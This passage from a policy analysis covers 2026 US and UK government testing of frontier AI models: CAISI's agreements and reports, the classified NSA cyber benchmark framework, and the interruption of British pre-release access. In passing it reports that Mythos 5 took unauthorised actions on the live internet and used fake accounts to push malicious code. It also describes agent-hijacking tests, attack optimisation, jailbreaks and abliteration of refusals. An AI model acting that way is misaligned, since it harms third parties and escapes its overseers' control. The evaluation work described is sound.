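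According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is a bad sign for CAISI, but not conclusive, because developers choose what to report, and CAISI may have shared its findings in confidence or focused on dangerous abilities instead of safeguards.

### Wider coverage or thinner coverage

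The new agreements may reflect real growth in CAISI's testing capacity, even though its regular budget stayed the same. With access to five developers, CAISI can compare rival models before release and is less likely to be surprised by a new ability at a company it has never tested. Its tools had also improved since the public benchmarks of 2024. By March 2026 it had built a replica of an office software suite, filled with thousands of realistic files, to test whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent. It had also built a system that improves attacks through repeated variation and selection, to measure how much effort it takes to break into different models. Agreements with outside evaluators such as METR and SecureBio gave it access to private benchmarks.

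CAISI may instead have spread the same small staff over more companies. Suppose it has 25 people, half of whom run evaluations, and each evaluation takes a month. At two evaluations a month, each gets about six people. If the three new developers submit models as often as the first two did, the pace rises to five a month and each evaluation gets two or three people. CAISI could avoid this by testing fewer models from each company, but then the extra agreements would add less than they seem to.

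How much each evaluation suffers depends on the type of test. Running an existing automated suite on a fifth company's model takes computing power and a few days of an engineer's time, while expert red-teaming needs the same scarce specialists every time. IFP expects test suites to last for many years once CAISI has built them, which would free staff to run more evaluations. That seems optimistic for cyber security, where models could soon solve most of UK AISI's expert-level tasks.

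The agreements most likely broadened CAISI's automated coverage more than they deepened its tests. NIST requested 34 more positions, in part to meet "rapidly expanding demands" on CAISI, which suggests that it also thought the existing staff were not enough.

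## The 2026 halt to public US test reports and the move to classified testing

In June 2026, a month after NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. President Trump had just ordered a new testing process with a classified benchmark, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) has the deciding role. CAISI kept testing models and its agreements apparently stayed in force, so counting agreements would not have revealed the change.

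### What stopped

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The Wall Street Journal first reported the halt a week later, in an article the Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Unnamed people told the Journal that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had instructed CAISI to stop publishing while agencies carried out the order. They also said CAISI was still evaluating models internally.

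According to the article's sources, the web page about the three May agreements disappeared because White House officials told CAISI to take it down while they finished the order. Someone counting agreements on the government's website in late May might have found only the two from 2024.

The instruction does not appear to be public, and nothing in the order forbids CAISI from publishing. The order does not mention CAISI, though it requires the lead agencies to consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. The halt may have been part of a dispute over who should test models, since some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

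Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter on 26 June. Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and White House science director Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's involvement, but argued that CAISI's public reports helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd cited the Journal's article, so his letter is not independent evidence that the halt took place.

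Three weeks later, on 17 July, CAISI released its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese open-weight model. On 23 July, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, released a shorter report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The complete halt had lasted about six weeks. It ended before the agencies had finished their main tasks under the order, so either the instruction had an exception for Chinese models or officials relaxed it.

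Without the leak to the Journal, outsiders would probably not have noticed the halt, because gaps of two months or more between CAISI's reports were normal. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, eleven weeks before the GLM-5.2 report. An earlier evaluation, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, dates from November 2025.

The GLM-5.2 report also shows that CAISI continued testing during the halt to public reports. Z.ai released the model on 16 June and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July, so all the testing took place after the Journal had reported the halt.

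### The missing parts of the July reports

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, thought the new reports were incomplete. He wrote to the commerce secretary on 13 August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to research this subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

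CAISI's GLM-5.2 report is consistent with Khanna's complaint. It covers the model's general abilities, hacking ability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but has no section on censorship or propaganda. The Kimi K3 report covers only cyber security, but it is weaker evidence because the two institutes described it as preliminary and said the way Moonshot hosted the model had limited their tests.

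CAISI may have tested GLM-5.2 for propaganda and withheld the results, or it may not have run the tests. Khanna seems to have been unsure too, since he criticised CAISI for not publishing such findings and then asked whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda at all. It is also unclear whether the June instruction contributed to the omission.

Full reports on American models had almost stopped long before June 2026. The last known one is the joint report on o1 from December 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

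However, the GLM-5.2 report includes scores for three American models for comparison. On ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. CAISI ran the American models with their "system-level" safeguards off, which public users cannot do, but did not remove the models' trained refusals.

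A report on a Chinese company's model revealed that CAISI had reduced-safeguard versions of models from both OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026, a detail CAISI left out when it announced its agreements. The depth row of the coding sheet can now include this access.

The Kimi K3 report is vaguer about American models. Its text does not name "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which averaged 28.5 out of 32 steps on the simulated network "The Last Ones". The two institutes may have had a new rule about naming American models, or may just have written a shorter summary.

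By November CAISI had "stopped publishing its research", according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. This is wrong if it refers to the whole period since June, which includes the two July reports. It could be right about the months after 12 August, when the institutes updated the Kimi K3 report.

### How the new procedure works

The text of the order is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its testing procedure has five steps:

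1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber security agency, develop a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They set a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing meets the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other defence officials where appropriate.
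4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The access comes with rules on confidentiality, security and nondisclosure.
5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get early access.

The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply. The period ends when the model goes to the first trusted partners, which may be long before its public release. This avoids the gap left by the words "public release" in the 2024 memoranda.

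The order does not specify how the NSA can classify a model before it has access to it. Step 4 covers only models that the director has already designated, but the director presumably needs benchmark results to designate a model. The developer could run the benchmark itself if it had staff with security clearances, or give the NSA some access earlier.

The order is also ambiguous about who controls the results. The agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives the NSA's director the power to make "such a determination". Budd took this to mean that the director decides when to share. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, took it to mean that the director decides whether a model crosses the threshold. Hickok's reading fits the rest of the section better, since otherwise no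 specific official would have the power to designate models.

The procedure is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. It sets no consequence for a developer that declines to take part or for a model that performs poorly in testing. The administration has other means of pressure, though. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

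The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so the order gives no direct reason to classify or stop publishing the results of CAISI's tests of whether models can help with biological or chemical weapons.

The transfer of work to the NSA could have increased the American state's capacity to test hacking ability in the same months that its public output shrank. The NSA employs far more hacking specialists than CAISI could on its small budget, and in August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. CISA is in a weaker position to help. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's "gutting of agencies" has damaged trust in its ability to oversee AI risks.

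### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework detailing these steps. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said they met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably resemble evaluations already under way.

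On 4 August White House staff briefed companies on the framework. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

The administration then faced requests for the text from several directions:

- On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy asked for it under the Freedom of Information Act, in Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). On 1 September it sued four federal bodies for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).
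- A group of senators wrote in August that testing ultimately needs a public framework in law. The letter is available as the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).
- On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the other signatories range from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the libertarian-leaning Americans for Prosperity.

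The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or even disclose taking part. That month, the administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy over the lawsuit. Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

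The public therefore knows less about the framework's terms than NIST disclosed about the 2024 memoranda. A coding sheet for the framework would list even the parties as "unknown", except for companies that identify themselves. Altman identified OpenAI when he said it had submitted GPT-6 Astra, according to CBS News.

### Three reasons for hidden results

Commercial confidentiality keeps a company's plans and unfixed weaknesses secret. A developer may also want to review an institute's draft for trade secrets. Outsiders don't see the results for unreleased models, and later see only what the developer includes in its own safety report, which may leave out embarrassing findings. But the developer can still confirm that a test took place, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their posts of September 2025. The need for confidentiality also weakens with time, because a company has much less to protect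 once a model is on sale and its known flaws are fixed.

An institute may decide for itself that some details are too dangerous to publish, which is probably why UK AISI withheld its biology results in 2024. Outsiders could not see the findings, but they knew the tests had happened because the institute said so. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI kept its sensitive biology questions private but published how often the model answered them. Outsiders can easily tell this kind of withholding from inactivity as long as the institute announces what it is withholding.

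Classification goes further because it is a legal restriction. An institute can later decide to publish its own confidential results, but an official who reveals classified ones may be committing a crime. Classification can hide the result, the method, the pass mark and the fact that a test took place. Hickok adds that a developer's own staff may not learn how their model scored if they lack clearances. The public cannot tell how many models the NSA has tested, if any, unless someone authorized to disclose the tests does so.

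In June, officials ordered CAISI not to publish but left the material unclassified, so the order does not belong to any of these types. The framework also seems to be unclassified, since the White House was willing to share it with companies.

The fewer of its tests an institute reports publicly, the less the absence of a report reveals about whether it tested a model. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an institute has tested a new model, and then sees no report. If the institute publishes reports on 80 per cent of its tests, the chance that it tested this model falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17 per cent. If it publishes reports on 10 per cent, the chance falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5), or about 47 per cent. If it publishes none, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

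Before the halt, the public knew something about roughly one in ten of the evaluations under CAISI's agreements. A lack of public information about tests of an American model was therefore already almost no evidence that CAISI hadn't tested it, and the halt changed this little. The main loss was the content of the reports that CAISI would otherwise have published.

### The case for secrecy

Test results can help attackers. If a report shows that one model is unusually good at breaking into a certain kind of system, criminals know which model to use, and they can copy a jailbreak from a detailed account of it. Hickok, who opposes the order's approach, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

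Secret material can also make a test better. ExploitBench uses 41 publicly known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, so descriptions of them may have been in a model's training data. The NSA could build tasks from flaws that only it knows about, which would show whether a model can find new flaws. Publishing those tasks would reveal the flaws to attackers.

The threshold may be worth keeping secret, since a developer that knew its exact value could tune a model to score just below it and avoid the designation without making the model much less dangerous.

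Semafor's opinion piece *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the administration on different grounds. It argues that nobody can yet certify an AI model as safe, so the public is not missing a reliable verdict. It says the reviews are really meant to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, and that a state would keep such knowledge secret anyway.

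These arguments justify hiding the test tasks and some findings, at least for a while, but they are a much weaker case for hiding the rules. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* concedes that details useful to attackers should stay secret but sees no reason to withhold definitions and general criteria. ARI's coalition makes a similar distinction.

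Good tests can also be private without being classified. CAISI wrote PortBench, which measures whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. It keeps the tasks private but publishes the scores. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. This result gave readers reason to doubt Z.ai's claim, even though they could not see the tasks.

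### The case against secrecy

The main objection to classified testing is that outsiders cannot catch mistakes, though the NSA's staff may. Readers could notice the conflicting apprentice scores in the 2024 report on o1 only because both were published. Similarly, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in the first of the July 2026 reports and 24 per cent in the second, and the institutes do not explain the difference. A change in the test setup probably caused it, but anyone with the hardware can download the model and check.

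The NSA's double role makes this worse, because its director helps set the standard and then decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this weakens the framework's credibility because no outside body with the right expertise validates the results. The director does have to consult several other officials. They may notice a political problem with a decision, but most are unlikely to rerun the tests.

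Public reports also give everyone a shared baseline. CAISI rates American and Chinese models on one scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one should solve it about 91 per cent of the time. On this scale, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Without such reports, companies and legislators have to compare models using the developers' own figures, which may come from different tests.

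The framework's secrecy also creates problems. ARI's coalition warns that rules known only to the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Homeland Security Newswire points out that people may suspect favouritism whether the government approves a model or blocks it. Hickok notes that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. She also doubts that foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use.

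Some of these criticisms treat the framework as a system for approving products, like drug or car testing. Formally, it is a voluntary arrangement for early access, and an intelligence agency can use it well without convincing the public of anything. The criticisms become more serious if the government uses the test results to influence which models companies release, because the companies and their customers could then lose money over results they cannot challenge.

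For measuring testing capacity, the loss of outside checks matters most. The number of companies taking part in a classified programme does not indicate how good the programme is.

### What the government could publish

In their letter, the senators asked the administration for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. The same division could work for test reports, with a public part describing the testing and a classified part containing the findings.

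The table lists five facts that an agency could put in the public part.

| Fact | What it would tell outsiders | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests and models | Whether the agency is testing at all | The agency needs a fixed rule for what counts as one test |
| Dates | Whether testers started before the model reached outsiders | Dates can reveal a company's release plans |
| Days of access | Whether there was time for manual probing as well as automated tests | None that is serious |
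| Level of access | Whether testers had a version with fewer safeguards | Thieves might learn which agency has such a version |
| Domains | Which dangers nobody tested for | A gap might tempt an attacker |

A delay would solve most of the problem with dates. An agency could publish the facts about each test three months after the model's release, or combine all its tests in a quarterly notice. Combined figures give companies limited protection, because few developers build such models and a single large release may be easy to identify.

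A hypothetical quarterly notice might read: "We ran nine tests on four models from three developers. Access lasted 3 to 12 days and began before any outside release. Two developers supplied versions with reduced safeguards. Six tests covered cyber security and three covered biology." Such a notice would fit in one paragraph without revealing what any model can do.

Such a notice would show whether the agency was active. It would also reveal cursory testing, such as two days with an ordinary account, and show whether new agreements had led to more tests or to shorter ones. Outsiders would no longer have to guess, as they do with CAISI's "more than 40" evaluations.

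Outsiders could not judge the quality of the tests from the notice alone, because Norland's first-year institute could truthfully publish one that looked respectable. They would also need to know how many weaknesses the developers fixed because of the tests and whether someone competent had reviewed the methods.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres that already work for the Defense Department and have secure facilities, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models as a third party in the review. The agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres take no money from AI developers, so they have no stake in a favourable result. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and may be reluctant to contradict it. A second secret assessment would still be better than relying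 on one, although the public would have to trust the centres' judgement without seeing the evidence.

Outsiders would learn more from scores for models already on sale. If the NSA published several older models' scores on its benchmark, outsiders could see whether the test separates strong models from weak ones, and the tasks would stay secret. CAISI did this for PortBench in July 2026, publishing scores and margins of error for five models, three of them American.

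## The 2026 interruption of British access to American models

In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic had already launched one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without giving it to the institute. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. No developer is known to have cancelled its agreement with UK AISI in those weeks, so a count of agreements would not have changed.

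### From the June directive to the October reversal

The administration had restricted foreign access before. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by "any foreign national", including the company's own foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic found it so hard to block only foreign nationals that it cut off all customers. The order's wording also covered UK AISI's British staff. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the Financial Times, says that the government acted after finding a jailbreak and that Anthropic kept the models off the world market for several weeks. By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets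 access* (2026).

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners, all American. The company said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to other partners in the US and abroad. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

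Politico reported on 24 September that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners got the models. According to Stan, the official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, Britain's AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in a speech that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him on several weeks of talks with the US government and the developers to "retain access". The talks took place at the United Nations in New York and at a royal gathering at Dumfries House in Scotland.

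### Which parts are confirmed

Some of these claims have much better support than others.

| Claim | Original report | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 before its release | Financial Times, citing British officials | UK AISI's director confirmed it in writing |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models | Politico, citing two unnamed people | An unnamed British official confirmed it to Bloomberg |
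| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Financial Times, as a suspicion among some British officials | None |
| The White House reversed the request | Telegraph | Narayan's speech is consistent with it |
| Narayan's lobbying brought about the reversal | Telegraph | His account of the talks is consistent with it |

The director, Henry de Zoete, wrote about Mythos 5.1 to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. ITPro quotes him as saying "no organisations outside of the US" had access to the model.

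CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that Politico had two sources, a person familiar with the matter and the senior American official. The British official who spoke to Bloomberg was a third. The request very probably happened, since the sources include officials from both countries, but nobody confirmed it under their own name. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that OpenAI declined to comment.

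It is less certain that the request led Anthropic to limit the launch of Mythos 5.1 to Americans. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents this as fact, but Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request. Anthropic had just spent the summer dealing with export controls and might have limited the launch without being asked. It could also have been cautious because Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a British test, but that explanation is weaker because Anthropic excluded every foreign organisation, not just UK AISI.

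The Telegraph is the only source for the reversal. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes it to that newspaper throughout and adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond. Narayan's speech confirms that testing was under way, but not that Washington had changed its position. Ministers never said that the institute had lost access more widely.

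### Which models UK AISI still received

| Model | Did UK AISI have it before release? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Yes | The institute published its tests |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Yes | A minister told the House of Lords |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | No | De Zoete's letter |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | Unclear | None either way |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Yes | De Zoete's letter and UK AISI's own report |
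| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (September) | Unclear | ITPro links them to the request, without confirmation |
| Gemini 4 Argon (autumn) | Probably | Narayan's speech |

British access reached a high point in the spring and early summer. The Star describes UK AISI as the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. In June a minister told the Lords that UK AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with pre-release access to both Mythos and Fable, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

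UK AISI published its report on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after Politico's article, but it had finished testing the model before the article appeared. The Cabinet Office had told ITPro by 9 September that the tests took place "only last week". Nobody has given a date for the White House's request, so the report does not show whether the institute still had early access to OpenAI's models after the request.

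The Astra test could still be consistent with the American official's claim that the policy applied to every new model. OpenAI had submitted Astra to the US government, so American agencies could have finished their review before UK AISI began testing. Alternatively, the policy may have been newer, or less consistently applied, than the official suggested.

The institute had access to a leading American model, Gemini 4 Argon, in October, but this is weak evidence that the request had lapsed, because the model comes from Google and Politico's report named only OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express noted that Narayan did not list the other models under test. Later in October, UK AISI reported on the behaviour of Mythos 5 and some newer models, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). This suggests that testing continued,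 though the institute could have tested the newer models after their release.

UK AISI may also have been able to learn something about Mythos 5.1 by testing Fable 5.1. Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* explains that Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells more widely, uses the same underlying model with stricter protections on cyber security and biology. With an ordinary account, the institute could test those protections but not how the model behaves without them. That behaviour matters more for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic supplies it to partners with fewer protections.

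### UK AISI's resources and arrangements

The institute had grown a great deal by the time of the request. In May 2024 it had just over 30 staff in London and had published results on five models already available to the public, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. By 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff. Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ* says the government allotted it £240 million in 2025, enough for about three and a half years at its annual budget of £66 million. The Star gives £360 million, presumably also a total for several years.

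Public statements and reports identify at least eight models that UK AISI tested before release, from the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra. The real number is probably much higher, because the institute does not publish every test.

Its test environments include the two simulated networks from its work on Mythos Preview. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so ten attempts at each network can use up to two billion. A closed model processes those tokens on its developer's servers, so if the developer withdraws the model, the test also loses part of its computing power.

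The arrangements with developers are voluntary. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords in May 2026 that UK AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, but "engaged" could mean anything from a full test to a meeting. When asked in Parliament in July 2025 whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

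Even a British law requiring access might not have helped in September. Anthropic would have had to choose between British law and the wishes of its own government, and it could have avoided the legal requirement by continuing not to sell Mythos 5.1 in Britain.

### What changed and what did not

Nothing suggests that UK AISI lost specialists or tests between 1 September and 11 October. It lacked only Mythos 5.1, and could have run its hacking challenges on the model the day it received it. Access can therefore change while the other parts of testing capacity stay the same.

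That holds for an interruption of a few weeks, but a longer one would probably damage the rest as well. Some of the institute's specialists could earn more at a developer and presumably work at the institute because they get to examine models that few others have seen. Its tests would also become less useful, since staff adjust their difficulty by running them on the strongest models available.

According to Politico, the White House requested that American agencies test first, which could prevent British pre-deployment testing without forbidding it. If a developer finishes a model 40 days before release and the American review takes 30 days, the maximum under the voluntary US framework, UK AISI has ten days left, enough for automated tests and perhaps a little manual probing. If the developer finishes the model only 30 days before release, the same review leaves UK AISI no time to test before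 deployment, even if the developer is willing.

The request was apparently not legally binding, but the developers had their own reasons to comply. According to Enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, relaying Politico, they had to choose between withholding their models from one of the best-resourced government testers in the world and risking the White House's displeasure. After the June directive, Anthropic knew that the administration could follow a request with an order.

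British access therefore requires the developer's consent and at least the tacit consent of the US government, while CAISI needs only the developer's. An identical memorandum with the same company is worth less to the British than to the Americans, because a third party can suspend it.

More agreements with American developers would give little protection against this kind of interruption. Suppose Britain has agreements with four developers, each with a 10 per cent chance of being interrupted in a given year. If the interruptions are independent, the chance of losing all four is 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or one in 10,000. If they all come from the same decision in Washington, the chance is one in ten. Real agreements fall in between, since a request might name two companies and leave out a third. An agreement with a developer based elsewhere would add more security, provided its models were good enough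 to be worth testing.

### Recording access by model

A better indicator would have one entry for each model instead of one for each agreement. Each entry would give the dates when testers received the model and when it was first released to outsiders, along with the version and level of access. It would also list everyone who could withdraw access and record whether anyone had done so before. The British entry for Mythos 5.1 would show no access before release. The entry for GPT-6 Astra would show early access with OpenAI's cyber filters off, and that either OpenAI or the US government could have prevented this access.

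An observer could then calculate what share of new models an institute tested before release. The table above includes six OpenAI and Anthropic models from September. UK AISI certainly had early access to one, certainly lacked it for another, and may have had it for the other four, so its coverage was between one in six and five in six. This range is too wide to be much use, but it shows how little the public knew about British access that month. The number of agreements would not show this, because it did not change.

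De Zoete's letter contains a possible objection to counting models in this way. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes him as saying that UK AISI can test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps". If Astra and Mythos 5.1 had similar abilities, a thorough test of Astra would have shown the British government most of what both could do, and missing one would matter less than the count implies. This argument is reasonable for abilities but weaker for safeguards, because each company builds its own, and a week spent attacking OpenAI's filters reveals almost nothing about Anthropic's. The indicator could allow for this by recording abilities and safeguards separately.

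Commercial secrecy need not prevent this, since UK AISI could publish each entry on the day of the model's release. The institute's own habits may be a bigger obstacle. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper before the director confirmed it in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained on 7 September that the institute had left the committee's July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months and had then offered a date in a parliamentary recess.

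### Whether the quick reversal shows that access is durable

According to the Telegraph, the restriction ended 17 days after Politico revealed it and 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. This could be seen as a successful stress test, because the British government objected, the White House gave way, and the developers apparently resumed sharing models without a new treaty or law. UK AISI has also found weaknesses in American products that their makers then fixed, so an administration that wants secure American models has a practical reason to let the institute continue.

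The delay may not have done much harm either. UK AISI estimated in May that AI cyber ability was doubling every 4.7 months on its measure, according to Shah. At that pace, ability grows by about a fifth in 40 days, so an institute that far behind could catch up quickly.

Reversing the interruption cannot restore UK AISI's chance to test Mythos 5.1 before release. UK AISI can test the model later, if Anthropic allows it, but any weakness it finds will already have been in the product that Anthropic's partners were using.

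The reversal also left the decision with the White House, which made no reported promise about future models. The administration had imposed and lifted two restrictions in four months, the June directive and the September request, both at its own discretion. In July a House of Commons committee had already warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access, as Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports. In August, according to the Financial Times, the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the risk. After Mythos 5.1, some in Britain feared that reviews of the most advanced models would become "the sole province of Washington", in the words of Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

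Narayan was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models, but he told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The episode is fair evidence that Britain can regain access after losing it. It is much weaker evidence of how often Britain will need to do so, or of whether the next restriction will end before an important release. A published American commitment to let British testing run alongside the US review would be stronger evidence that access will last, as would a case in which UK AISI received a model on time while American officials still had concerns about it.

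## Tests that need no developer agreement

A request from Washington could delay British tests of closed models because those models run only on their developers' servers. A tester who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it, whatever the developer or its government later decides. A count of access agreements leaves out the evaluations of Chinese open-weight models that CAISI has published since September 2025 and the joint tests, mostly on open-weight models, that a network of state institutes has run since November 2024.

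### What downloaded weights allow

CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and running them on its own cloud servers. Because CAISI sent no queries to Z.ai's API, the company could not see the questions, cap the number of attempts, close the account or change the model during the test.

CAISI used a compressed version of the model, which stores each weight with less precision, because Z.ai seemed to serve the same version to its own customers. Compression or a wrong setting can make a model perform worse than it should. To check for this, CAISI repeated two tests Z.ai had reported, one in science and one in mathematics, and reproduced the company's results.

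A tester with the weights can also train the model further, or find and remove the pattern of internal activity that goes with a refusal, a technique called abliteration. With a closed model, the tester has to ask the developer for a helpful-only version.

CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place and described its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The refusals probably made little difference to the hacking tests, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks on which CAISI counted refusals. They matter more for biology, where CAISI measured how often and in how much detail the model answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were right.

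The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI had published the weights, which is probably why they ran only some of their cyber tests. They had to estimate the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for other models. AISI had already tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own hacking challenges and simulated networks, and it planned to do the same with Kimi K3 once it could download the weights.

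### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's first evaluation of this kind compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it improved only modestly on DeepSeek's V3.1. CAISI also found that the model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was asked in Chinese, and 7 per cent in English.

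In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects, alongside three American models. The table gives the results as percentages, except for the overall score in the last row.

| Subject | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 32 | 46 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 73 | 79 | 74 |
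| Software | PortBench | 78 | 41 | 60 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 74 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 87 | 91 | 90 |
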